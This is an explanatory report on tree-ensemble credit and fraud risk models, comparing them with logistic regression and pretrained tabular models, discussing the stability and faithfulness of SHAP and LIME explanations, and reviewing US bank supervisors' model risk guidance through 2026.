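# Explaining tree-based credit and risk models, and the regulatory demand for stable explanations

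## Credit risk models and who needs them explained

A credit risk model is a statistical model that estimates how likely a borrower is to fail to repay. Lenders fit these models to records of past loans and use them to decide whom to accept, how much to lend and at what price. Many are tree ensembles, which add or average the outputs of hundreds or thousands of decision trees. They often rank borrowers well, but people cannot work out the reason for a refusal by reading that many trees, so lenders run a separate method afterwards to produce one. Applicants, bank staff and supervisors rely on these reasons, which can change even when nothing about the borrower has changed.

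### From application to decision

When someone applies for a credit card, the bank takes details such as income from the form and orders a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' records of how people have repaid. Software turns both into features, the model's inputs, such as the number of missed payments in the past year or the share of existing credit limits in use. The model uses them to estimate the probability of default (PD), the chance that the applicant will fail to repay within a set period, and the bank compares the PD with a cut-off. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) describes this sequence as typically taking seconds, with no person involved.

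A model can't estimate default until someone defines it. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the US research organisation FinRegLab, Zhao and Cochran (2025) counted a loan as defaulted if, within 12 months of its opening, the borrower fell 90 days behind or went bankrupt, or the lender wrote off the debt, repossessed the collateral or began foreclosure. Of the 424,546 consumers in their sample, 2.25% defaulted. They then simulated three lenders that refused applicants whose probability of default (PD) was above 3%, 5% and 7% respectively, roughly the risk appetites of prime, near-prime and subprime lenders. The first two would refuse an applicant with a PD of 5.4%, and the third would offer a loan.

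Like almost all credit data, the sample contains only people who obtained credit somewhere, because a loan that no lender made has no repayment record. Lenders often fill this gap with assumptions about how the people they turned away would have performed.

People still review some credit applications. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes cut-off bands, which are ranges of scores within which a member of staff reviews the case. The text dates from March 2007, but the arrangement is still a useful example of where a loan officer works with a model's output.

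Similar models serve other decisions. Banks use scores to set credit limits and prices. Some banks also use their own PD estimates to calculate the capital they must hold against losses, and *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, names Intesa Sanpaolo as one that has used machine learning for this. Insurers use models to price policies. Fraud teams score individual payments and must do so much faster. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a system of 250 trees and 87 features that handles about 4.2 million transactions a day, about 0.08% of them fraudulent. The system has 200 milliseconds to compute the features, score and explanation for each transaction.

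### Trees, forests and boosting

The traditional model for lending is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into the probability of default (PD). The sum is the log-odds of default, the logarithm of PD/(1 − PD).

A decision tree sorts borrowers using a series of questions. For example, the first question might be whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year and, if she did, the second might be whether she uses more than 80% of her credit limits. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, and the PD at a leaf is the share of past borrowers there who defaulted, perhaps 9% for those who answer yes twice and 1% for those who missed no payment. To grow the tree, an algorithm tries many possible questions on past loans, keeps the one that best separates defaulters from the rest, and repeats the search within each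 group.

A single small tree is easy to read, but its estimates are unstable. If a leaf holds forty past borrowers of whom two defaulted, its PD is 5%; one more default makes it 7.5%. A slightly different sample of loans may even change the tree's first question and, as a result, everything below it. A random forest reduces this instability by averaging the PDs of many trees, each grown on its own random draw of the loans and considering only a random subset of features at each split. According to *Ensemble methods*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, some of the trees' errors then cancel out, though this sometimes adds a slight bias.

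Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence. It starts with the same prediction for everybody, such as the average default rate, and compares it with what happened to each past loan. It fits a small tree to the errors, so that groups with more defaults than predicted receive an upward correction. It adds a fraction of that correction to the running total, recalculates the errors, and fits the next tree to them. For credit models the total is usually in log-odds. If the starting point is an average PD of 2.25%, the starting log-odds are about −3.77. If all the trees together add 0.90 for one applicant, the total is −2.87, which corresponds to a PD of about 5.4%.

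Real tree-based credit models are too large for a person to read through. Zhao and Cochran built theirs with XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting. The version that used only credit bureau data has 1,414 trees, each up to seven questions deep, so scoring one applicant can take almost ten thousand questions. The method is common in finance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported AI uses, more than three times the share of the next model type.

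The usual measure of how well a model ranks risks is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher PD than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On loans that Zhao and Cochran held back from training, logistic regression with credit bureau data reached 0.8653 and XGBoost 0.8831. This means that out of 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid, the first model ranked about 865 correctly and the second about 883.

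AUC depends only on how a model ranks borrowers. Doubling every PD would leave the AUC unchanged, but a lender with a 5% cut-off would start refusing people whose PD had been 3%. This is why the FDIC manual treats calibration, which matches scores to default rates, as a separate task from ranking.

### Explaining a decision and explaining a model

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as an applicant's probability of default (PD) of 5.4%. It often consists of attributions, which measure how much each feature contributed. A global explanation describes which features matter most across the whole model and how the PD changes as each feature rises or falls. Banks need both. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) lists among the requirements of credit scoring a general account of the algorithm and the ability to identify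 any applicant's most adverse characteristics.

One common way to get a global explanation is to average local ones. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, did this for a model that predicts default on UK mortgages, using data on six million loans. The complex model and a simpler one had similar main drivers overall. But the working paper behind the post, *Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), also found that explanations differed significantly between groups of loans. An average can hide these differences. If a feature raises the PD in one group and lowers it in another, its signed contributions may cancel, so it seems irrelevant even though it decided many cases.

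The other distinction is where the explanation comes from. The structure of a readable model, such as a small tree or a scorecard (a table of points for each answer), is itself the explanation. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. The two best-known methods are SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near one case. In the Bank of England survey, 64% of the firms using AI used SHAP.

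The line between the two depends on a model's size as well as its type. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes. A single path through one of the deeper trees in Zhao and Cochran's ensemble already reaches that limit, and the ensemble has 1,413 other trees. A person could inspect every step in the ensemble and still not have a reason to give the applicant.

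### Four audiences

An applicant who is refused credit wants to know what in the file caused the refusal and what would change the decision. A US lender must give or offer the specific principal reasons in an adverse action notice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual may suit a lay reader better than technical detail. For example, the bank could say that it would have approved the mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. Explaining the attributions to applicants may be harder than producing them. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) reports on interviews with banks and supervisors. Staff at one bank thought it was technically possible to explain their model to customers, but only if they thoroughly understood which narratives different groups would follow. They regarded the model's developers as the most important audience for explanations.

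The loan officer needs an explanation before making the decision, while there is still time to disagree with the model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) uses lending as a worked case, in which the officer asks why the model favours approval or denial and how similar people repaid in the past. A list of attributions answers only the first question, so the paper's toolkit also retrieves past borrowers with similar profiles. Many banks run a new model beside an older system of business rules, and according to the interviews, an explanation is especially important when the two disagree.

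Validation is a critical review of whether a model is sound and performs as intended, and the validator should be independent of the model's developers. The FDIC manual divides validation into an assessment of the model's design, continuing monitoring, and a comparison of forecasts with outcomes. Explanations help mainly with assessing the design. For example, a validator who finds that the PD falls as missed payments rise has probably found an error in the data. The validator must also ask how the model will behave in conditions outside its training data, which Jung and Bracke consider the hardest question to answer comprehensively. Their example is a mortgage rate of 10%, which is outside the range they plotted. A linear model extends its line to that rate, but a tree has no split above the highest rate in its training data, so it treats 10% like the highest rates it was trained on, regardless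 of how such a rate would affect borrowers.

Supervisors review this work rather than repeat it. FDIC examiners check selected parts of a bank's validation and judge whether the process is adequate, so they rely heavily on documentation. The CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) lists traceable documentation and fairness metrics among the needs of regulators. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues match global explanations with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with customers, but regulators can need local explanations too. In the fraud system described above, regulators and compliance officers need to reconstruct the reasoning behind any single blocked payment, which will be difficult if a second run of the explainer gives reasons that differ from those in the log.

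### Stability and faithfulness

Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes. The term is vague unless one specifies what changed, and researchers use it for at least four different things.

The simplest case is running the explainer twice with the same model, applicant and settings. LIME uses randomly altered copies of the applicant's data, and some versions of SHAP sample combinations of features, so the two runs can return different attributions. Any difference is noise from the explainer.

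A small change in the applicant's data is harder to judge. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation that any small change in the input can produce. For a model f, an applicant x, an explanation Φ and a radius r, it is

SENS(x) = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

Low values are not always desirable, because a tree ensemble's output changes in steps. If a tree splits at an income of $40,000, applicants earning $39,900 and $40,100 land in different leaves and may receive noticeably different PDs. An accurate explanation then has to change abruptly too.

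Lenders also retrain their models. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a case study of credit card default, defines stability as the consistency of SHAP explanations across model runs. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) discusses how retraining a gradient-boosted model can reorder its SHAP feature ranking even when the old and new models are equally valid. SHAP may describe each model correctly in this case. The instability arises in training, so a more precise explainer would not remove it.

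Finally, explanations change over time as the economy changes, the lender enters new markets, and someone updates the background data, the set of cases against which SHAP compares the applicant. Some of this change is legitimate, so a shift over a year doesn't prove there is a fault. For example, if job losses start to predict default more strongly in a recession, a retrained model should give them more weight, and its explanations should reflect that.

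Faithfulness, which is separate from stability, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. A program that explains every refusal with the sentence "too many recent applications for credit" is perfectly stable, because the sentence stays the same if the program is rerun, the applicant's income changes, the model is retrained or five years pass. Suppose the model ignores recent applications, and two missed payments raise one applicant's PD from 2.4% to 5.4%. The explanation she receives is false, and she may spend a year avoiding new credit, which would not lower her PD.

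Yeh and colleagues make the same point formally: the explanation that minimises sensitivity is a constant one, which they call vacuous. Their measure of faithfulness, infidelity, catches the error. It treats the attributions φ as a forecast of how the output will respond when someone changes the input by an amount I, and averages the squared error of the forecast over many such changes:

INFD = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

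Removing both missed payments lowers the PD by 3 percentage points, but the constant explanation predicts no change, so its squared error is 9. An explanation that assigned 1.5 points to each missed payment would have an error of zero. The result depends on which changes the tester includes. A test that changed only the number of recent applications would also show an error in the constant explanation, which predicts a change in the PD where the model produces none. But the same test would give a perfect score to any explanation that assigned zero to recent applications, even if it was wrong about missed payments.

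An explanation can also be faithful to the model but wrong about borrowers. Alonso Robisco and Carbo, of the Bank of Spain, generated artificial loan data in which they set the importance of each feature, trained models on the data, and checked whether the explanations recovered those importances. They call this accuracy and distinguish it from stability. Their check tests the model and the explainer together, so an explanation that faithfully described a badly fitted model would do poorly on it.

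## Why lenders still use tree ensembles

A lender could avoid many of the problems with post hoc explanations by keeping logistic regression. But tree ensembles usually rank borrowers a little better, often by 0.01 to 0.04 AUC on the same data, and need less data preparation. They are also easier to explain quickly than most other complex models. Since 2025, some neural networks have matched their accuracy on tabular data and pretrained models have exceeded it, though in credit the margin is small.

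It is less clear how many lenders rely on trees for credit decisions. Gradient boosting's 32% share in the Bank of England survey covers every kind of AI use, and a firm that scores loans with logistic regression may not count that as AI. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) call boosting the standard solution when the goal is a highly accurate scorecard, but they say only linear models, which include logistic regression, could claim to be the industry standard.

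### Mixed, skewed and missing data

Risk data come as tables, with a row for each borrower and columns of different types. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, used a public table of 32,581 loan applications. Its eleven features include income, a loan grade from A to G, and whether the applicant rents or owns a home. The interest rate is missing from 9.56% of the records and the length of employment from 2.75%, and the highest recorded age is 144.

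Amounts of money are usually very skewed. *Explainable AI for Credit Assessment in Banks* (de Lange, Melsom and colleagues, 2022) studied 13,969 customers of a Norwegian bank who had unsecured consumer loans. Their median savings balance was about 4,100 kroner, the mean was about 35,700 and the maximum was 6.25 million. If a logistic regression gave savings a single weight per krone, the largest balance would count about 1,500 times as much as the median one. That would not produce a sensible estimate of default risk, so analysts transform such features first.

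*Explainable artificial intelligence for credit scoring in banking* (Melsom, Vennerød and colleagues, 2022) describes how another Norwegian lender, Sparebanken Møre, transformed the inputs to its logistic regression. The bank capped deposits at 200,000 kroner and took the fifth root. A customer's first 10,000 kroner raise the transformed value by 6.3, the step from 100,000 to 200,000 raises it by 1.5, and anything above that adds nothing. The bank treated wealth, arrears and loan value in similar ways. These transformations help the model fit but make its weights harder to read, and Melsom and colleagues conclude that logistic regression is not automatically easy to interpret.

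A tree doesn't need these transformations, because a split depends only on the order of the values. Splitting deposits at 20,000 kroner separates the same customers as splitting their fifth root at 7.25. That split also stays the same whether the largest deposit is one million kroner or six million.

Splits also suit risks that change at a threshold. The logistic regression in de Lange and colleagues' study divided each of its six features into bins, each with its own weight. For the share of a loan still outstanding, it gave everyone below about 75% the same weight. LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, predicted notably lower risk for customers below about 17% than for the rest, and much higher risk for those above 95% than the logistic regression did. Finer bins might have captured some of this, but an analyst would have had to choose them, whereas LightGBM sets its thresholds from the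 data. The disadvantage is that a tree can approximate a smooth relationship only with steps.

Missing values also need less work. Logistic regression needs a number in every cell, or a separate category for "missing", while the main boosting programs can learn which branch a missing value should follow. This is useful when the gap itself is informative, as when a new customer has no balance from three months ago. De Lange and colleagues left such gaps in the data they gave to LightGBM.

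Trees also capture interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Customers who had drawn most of their available credit were far more likely to default if their accounts had held a positive balance only for short periods. For customers with long positive periods, heavy credit use lowered the PD. A tree can represent this by splitting on credit use and then splitting the heavy users on balance history. The bank's logistic regression gave every heavy user the same penalty. An analyst can add a term for a combination of features to a logistic regression, but the 18 features in the LightGBM model form 153 pairs, not counting combinations of three.

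Tree ensembles train quickly for complex models, though more slowly than logistic regression. At Sparebanken Møre, LightGBM took 142 seconds to train and logistic regression took one second. LightGBM then scored 10,000 records in 17 seconds, or 1.7 milliseconds each, which is fast enough for almost any lending decision.

### Two comparisons at Norwegian banks

Both Norwegian studies compared LightGBM with the kind of logistic regression the bank used, but their estimates of the gain differed greatly.

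De Lange and colleagues found the larger improvement when they compared LightGBM with a bank's own model. They counted customers as defaulting if they were at least 90 days overdue within the following 12 months, and 8.8% did. The bank's model had an AUC of 0.82 on the 40% of customers held back for testing, and LightGBM had an AUC of 0.96. But LightGBM also used more data, including features built from 13 million records of daily account movements. With only the bank's six features, its AUC was 0.89, so about half of the improvement came from the algorithm and half from the extra data.

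At a PD cut-off of 10%, LightGBM caught 467 of the 492 defaulters in the test set and the logistic regression caught 464. But LightGBM would have refused only 1,170 good customers, compared with 3,255 for the logistic regression. De Lange and colleagues estimated that switching to LightGBM would save 20 to 30 million kroner a year on the test customers, depending on the cut-off. Most of this is interest from good customers whom the logistic regression would have turned away. As a rough check, 2,085 extra customers with an average balance of 98,000 kroner, paying 10% interest, would bring in about 20 million kroner a year.

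This estimate probably overstates what a bank would gain. It counts interest as profit without deducting the cost of funding the loans. It also applies the same 10% cut-off to both models. At that cut-off, the logistic regression would refuse two-thirds of customers, although fewer than 9% defaulted, so a bank would probably choose a higher one for it. However, the estimate also assumes that the bank loses the whole remaining balance when a customer defaults, which makes any default that LightGBM misses more expensive.

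The researchers used each customer's last monthly record, which for a defaulter is the month before default. Someone who will be 90 days overdue next month is probably well behind already, and daily account movements are likely to show it. The AUC of 0.96 is therefore better evidence of how well the model works for monitoring existing customers than for assessing new applicants, who have no such history with the bank.

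Melsom and colleagues found a much smaller gain at Sparebanken Møre. Their data had 50,000 monthly customer records, mostly for mortgages, and 2% of them were followed by a default within a year. The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.927 and LightGBM had 0.936. The gap was wider for the area under the precision-recall curve, where the logistic regression had 0.198 and LightGBM had 0.243. This measure gives more weight to how many of the customers flagged as risky go on to default.

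How much this would help depends on where the bank sets its cut-off. With a cut-off of 2%, the logistic regression caught 174 of the 200 defaulters in the test data and wrongly flagged 1,510 other records. With a cut-off of 5%, LightGBM caught 170 and wrongly flagged 1,457. These results are nearly the same, so a bank that wanted to catch about 85% of defaulters would have gained practically nothing by switching to LightGBM.

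### Neural networks and pretrained models

Until 2025, there was a strong case that tree ensembles were the most accurate models for tabular data. Baesens and colleagues describe benchmarks published between 2015 and 2022 in which boosted trees generally matched or beat neural networks, often with less computing and tuning. In credit scoring, neural networks seemed more useful for other kinds of data, such as text.

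That changed with *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. It compared 16 models on 51 datasets, chosen from 1,053 candidates, in about 25 million runs. Neural networks such as TabM and RealMLP performed as well as boosted trees or better, and so did pretrained models on small datasets. By May 2026, the benchmark covered seven pretrained models, including TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026).

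TabPFN is the best-known line of pretrained models for tables. Its developers train a neural network on a very large number of artificial tables, teaching it to predict hidden outcomes in each one from the remaining rows. A bank gives the network its past loans and their outcomes, along with the new applicants, and the network produces the PDs in a single pass without further training. The first version could handle about 1,000 rows. TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, can handle a million rows with 200 features.

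Baesens and colleagues tested whether this works for credit. They compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of between 1,000 and 532,428 loans, using five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. They tuned the boosted trees and the neural networks but used the pretrained models as supplied. These are the average AUCs for the main methods:

| Method | Type | Average AUC |
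|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Pretrained | 0.764 |
| TabICLv2 | Pretrained | 0.760 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.750 |
| T2G-Former | Neural network | 0.749 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 0.747 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.725 |
| Logistic regression | Linear | 0.715 |

TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets, but its lead was small. Baesens and colleagues treated any difference below 0.01 as practically irrelevant. On that basis, they estimated a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is meaningfully better than CatBoost and a 43% probability that the two are equivalent.

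TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost was larger when data were scarce. With samples of 750 loans, its AUC was 0.700 against CatBoost's 0.677, and with 30,000 loans it was 0.763 against 0.754. CatBoost won on only one dataset, which had more than 300,000 loans. A large consumer lender therefore has less to gain from a pretrained model than a bank launching a new product.

A lender can have many loans but few defaults. When the researchers removed defaulters until only 0.25% of the loans were defaults, TabPFN-3 kept an AUC of 0.718, while CatBoost fell to 0.683, slightly below logistic regression's 0.689. This weakness is surprising because both Norwegian studies used boosting partly because it is reputed to handle rare defaults well.

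The data preparation may have hurt the trees' performance. The researchers filled in missing numbers before training, so the trees could not use their built-in handling of missing values. In tables with more than 99 features, they also replaced the original features with combinations of them, which hides any threshold in a single feature. Because the cross-validation did not hold out later years, the results show little about how well any of the models would predict in a recession. *TabArena* has a similar limitation, since it covers only data whose rows are independent draws from the same population.

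TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. CatBoost tended to overestimate it, by 1.27 points, while logistic regression was almost exactly right. A lender can correct TabPFN-3's underestimates with a separate calibration step, but without one it could approve more risky loans than it intended.

Results for ordinary neural networks are mixed. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, of which 15.2% led to default within a year. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.792, against 0.734 for logistic regression. This gain of 0.058 is larger than most reported for trees, so neural networks can also find patterns that a linear model misses. But beating logistic regression does not show that the network would beat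 a well-tuned tree ensemble. Pratama and Tseng found that a random forest and XGBoost outperformed every neural network they tested.

Alcarva's network also produced a larger gap in approval rates between groups than logistic regression did. The disparate-impact ratio, which is a disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by that of other applicants, was 0.58 for the network and 0.67 for logistic regression. Training the network to reduce this gap raised the ratio to 0.84 and lowered the AUC to 0.765, still well above that of logistic regression.

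### What trees offer besides accuracy

Even if pretrained models are slightly more accurate and need no tuning, one reason for a bank to stay with trees is that they fit the way banks already validate models. Like a logistic regression, a tree ensemble is fitted to the bank's own loans, so validators can examine the data, the fitting procedure and the results with familiar methods. Developers can also build in some of the validators' expectations, for example by preventing the PD from falling as missed payments rise.

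Baesens and colleagues argue that validating a pretrained model means examining the network itself, the past loans supplied to it, and how the bank uses the result. The network usually comes from outside the bank, and its supplier may change it. Sharing a network could save work, since evidence about its general behaviour might serve many banks, but each bank would still have to show that the network works on its own borrowers.

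Audits are also simpler with trees. To reproduce last year's refusal, a bank needs the saved ensemble and the applicant's features, and it can follow the applicant through every split. With a model such as TabPFN, the bank also needs the exact set of past loans it supplied at the time, because a different set could change the PD and its explanation. Baesens and colleagues say that validators should ask whether attributions stay stable when the past loans change, and whether they reflect the bank's borrowers or patterns from the artificial tables. These questions do not arise for a tree ensemble once training has finished.

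The advantage most specific to tree ensembles is that their predictions can be explained quickly. Computing Shapley values directly requires considering every combination of features, and the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees, uses the trees' structure to calculate exact attributions without checking each combination. The attributions are exact in that they have no sampling error, but they still depend on how the method treats absent features.

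Pratama and Tseng's work shows that a lender can lose fast explanations by going beyond trees. They combined four boosted-tree models and a neural network, using a second, small network to merge the predictions. No fast method exists for explaining such a mixture, so they used a general-purpose version of SHAP that runs the whole system repeatedly on altered inputs. They computed attributions for 100 of the 6,517 applications in their test set. That may be enough for research, but a lender has to be able to explain every refusal. The fraud system described earlier, with its 200-millisecond limit, would have even less time for a slow method.

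### When the gain is too small

Whether any of this justifies replacing logistic regression depends on how much accuracy the lender gains. The comparisons so far give a wide range:

| Comparison | Data | Logistic regression | Trees | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melsom and colleagues | 50,000 records, mostly mortgages | 0.927 | 0.936 (LightGBM) | 0.009 |
| Baesens and colleagues | Average of 14 datasets | 0.715 | 0.725 (XGBoost) | 0.011 |
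| Zhao and Cochran | US credit bureau data | 0.865 | 0.883 (XGBoost) | 0.018 |
| Baesens and colleagues | Average of 14 datasets | 0.715 | 0.750 (CatBoost) | 0.035 |
| De Lange and colleagues | Unsecured loans, same six features | 0.82 | 0.89 (LightGBM) | 0.07 |

A gain near the bottom of this range may be hard to distinguish from chance. The Hanley–McNeil approximation, which Pratama and Tseng use to calculate the uncertainty of an AUC, gives a standard error of about 0.013 for each model's AUC on the Sparebanken Møre test set, which has 200 defaults and 9,800 other records. That is more than the whole gain of 0.009. The uncertainty of the difference is smaller because both models scored the same records, but a bank should want more than 200 defaults before it relies on a gain of that size. The larger gain for CatBoost is not conclusive either. When Baesens and colleagues compared the best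 method of each type by its rank on the 14 datasets, the difference between CatBoost and logistic regression was not statistically significant, though a test with so few datasets can easily miss a real difference.

A real gain in AUC can still make little difference to decisions. Pratama and Tseng's combined system had an AUC 0.014 higher than their best single model, a gain similar to many of those trees show over logistic regression. At the cut-off they used, out of 1,422 defaults, it missed only six fewer than a tuned random forest, and it reduced the cost of errors by less than 2%. A lender that switched to the combined system would give up fast, exact attributions.

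A new model is also more likely to pay for itself at a larger lender. Suppose it avoids six defaults for every 6,500 applications, and each would have cost $10,000. A lender with 6,500 applications a year would save $60,000, which might not pay for one additional validation. A lender with 650,000 would save $6 million, while its costs for validating and explaining the model would be much less than 100 times the smaller lender's.

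The case for tree ensembles is strongest for a large lender with many past defaults, especially if it has detailed data that a simple model cannot use well. It is weakest for portfolios that are small or where defaults are rare. With 750 loans, CatBoost's lead over logistic regression was only 0.004, and with a default rate of 0.25% it fell behind. Before accepting a model that needs post hoc explanation, a lender should compare it with logistic regression at the cut-off the lender will use, on loans made after the training period. The lender should also try a readable model that allows for thresholds and a few interactions, since that may recover much of the gain.

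## What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors expect banks to understand their models, but the main US guidance has never required a model's explanations to be stable. In September 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared six documents from five countries on model risk management, a bank's system for developing, testing, approving and monitoring its models. They report no such requirement in any of the six, and only a couple mention explainability.

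A bank can still infer that its explanations should be stable, because an explanation that changes whenever someone reruns it is poor evidence that a model is sound. The strength of this inference depends on the wording of each text. Its importance also depends on whether the text is binding, and most are guidance rather than law.

### US guidance from 1997 to 2021

From 2011 to 2026, large US banks used SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Reserve wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Developers had to test each model to show that it was "accurate, robust, and stable".

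This phrase is the closest that US guidance came to demanding stability, but it applies to the model, so a tree ensemble can satisfy it while its explanations vary. Suppose an ensemble gives an applicant a PD of 5.4% every time the bank runs it, and the PD hardly moves when her income changes by a few dollars. LIME could still rank missed payments first on one run and credit use first on the next.

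Two other passages in SR 11-7 are more relevant to explanations. The Federal Reserve wanted validation to cover a model's reports as well as its inputs, processing and outputs, and a list of attributions for a loan officer is arguably a report. It also wanted documentation clear enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates. A SHAP ranking that is reversed on the next run would not give them that understanding. A validator therefore had reasonable grounds under SR 11-7 to test whether explanations were stable, but only if the bank used explanations as evidence.

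The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance for examiners, used "stability" in another sense. A "model stability" report compares current applicants with the people whose data the bank used to develop the model. For example, if 10% of that earlier group had scores in the lowest band and 20% of current applicants do, the bank has a warning that the model may not suit its new customers, long before enough loans have gone bad to measure the model's accuracy. The report compares only the distributions of scores and applicant characteristics, so it would show no change if the bank retrained its model and every applicant kept the same score for different reasons.

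The 1997 guidance did require banks to understand their scoring models thoroughly. The OCC returned to this in 2021 in *Model Risk Management*, a handbook for examiners. It defined the explainability of AI as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand how the AI reaches its decisions and what those decisions are. Examiners were to check whether a bank considered explainability when rating the risk of its AI models. If a model's soundness was hard to evaluate, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the OCC expected someone to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its use. The handbook did not specify how explainable a model had to be. Because its definition concerns bank staff, a bank could meet that definition with explanations that no applicant would understand.

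### The guidance of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC issued the same text with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), in which it also withdrew its 2021 handbook and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The OCC's definition of explainability and its instruction to understand scoring models thoroughly are therefore no longer in effect.

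SR 26-2 covers tree ensembles. The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. They stated that the principles apply to other kinds of AI. They also excluded rule-based software, but only if it has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Boosted trees may look like sets of rules, but they don't fall under this exclusion because a boosting program estimates those rules statistically from past loans.

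It is less clear whether the guidance covers the explainer. In 2011, the agencies defined a model as a method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories" to turn data into quantitative estimates. The 2026 definition leaves out "mathematical" and requires the method to be complex, a narrowing that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists among the key changes. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to turn an applicant's data into numbers, so a bank could easily have treated it as a model that needed its own validation under the old definition. The new definition makes it easier for a bank to argue that SHAP is just a reporting tool.

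The passage most relevant to explanations concerns conceptual soundness, which is whether a model's design makes sense for its purpose. A validator can check the design of a logistic regression directly, by confirming that the weight on missed payments raises the PD, but can't do that with a large tree ensemble. The agencies suggest that for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory. They do not define interpretability measures, but the term presumably includes SHAP.

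The agencies expect critical analysis of both the quality and the extent of the developers' evidence, and a bank can infer from this that explanations used as evidence need to be stable. If the developers' case for a model depends on a SHAP ranking, and the ranking changes when a validator reruns it or draws new background data, the evidence is weak. However, interpretability measures are only an example of what a bank might use. A bank could also support its ensemble's soundness by showing that a logistic regression gives most borrowers similar PDs, which requires no explanations of individual predictions and so no stable ones.

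The bank is also free to ignore the guidance. The agencies wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore could not fault a bank merely for failing to test the stability of its explanations. If unstable explanations led the bank to send applicants notices with false reasons for refusal, the agencies could act under the law on those notices, but not under SR 26-2.

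The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also apply to a smaller bank whose models are unusually numerous or complex. For example, it might apply to a bank with $5 billion in assets that lends nationwide using its own tree ensembles, but probably not to a community bank that buys one credit score from a vendor.

Two other changes could affect how soon a bank notices unstable explanations. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets the timing depend on the model's purpose, its method and how often the bank changes it. A lender that retrains its ensemble every quarter could review it more often than before, or could go several years without checking whether the main reasons for refusal had changed. SR 26-2 also describes the benefits of adequate records, such as continuity when staff leave,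 but drops the expectation that an outsider should be able to understand the model from them.

Sullivan & Cromwell describes the revision as a shift to a more flexible, principles-based approach. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the revision leaves bankers to resolve many concerns about AI themselves. The piece is mainly about agentic AI, but the point also applies to explanations of tree ensembles, because a bank must decide for itself which explanations to produce and how reliable they should be. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on model risk management, and on banks' use of AI in particular.

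### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC issued a separate framework, *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), on November 4, 2026. The OCC took the title from an executive order, and it is the US government's current term for AI in general. The framework has sixteen components, including governance, testing and documentation, and covers AI in credit decisions and fraud detection.

A footnote limits the framework's role for tree-based credit models. The OCC states there that the April principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic AI. If a tree ensemble only calculates PDs, the bank should look mainly to SR 26-2. If an AI agent collects the applicant's documents, runs the ensemble and sends the refusal, examiners may use the framework for the agent, while the April guidance still covers the ensemble.

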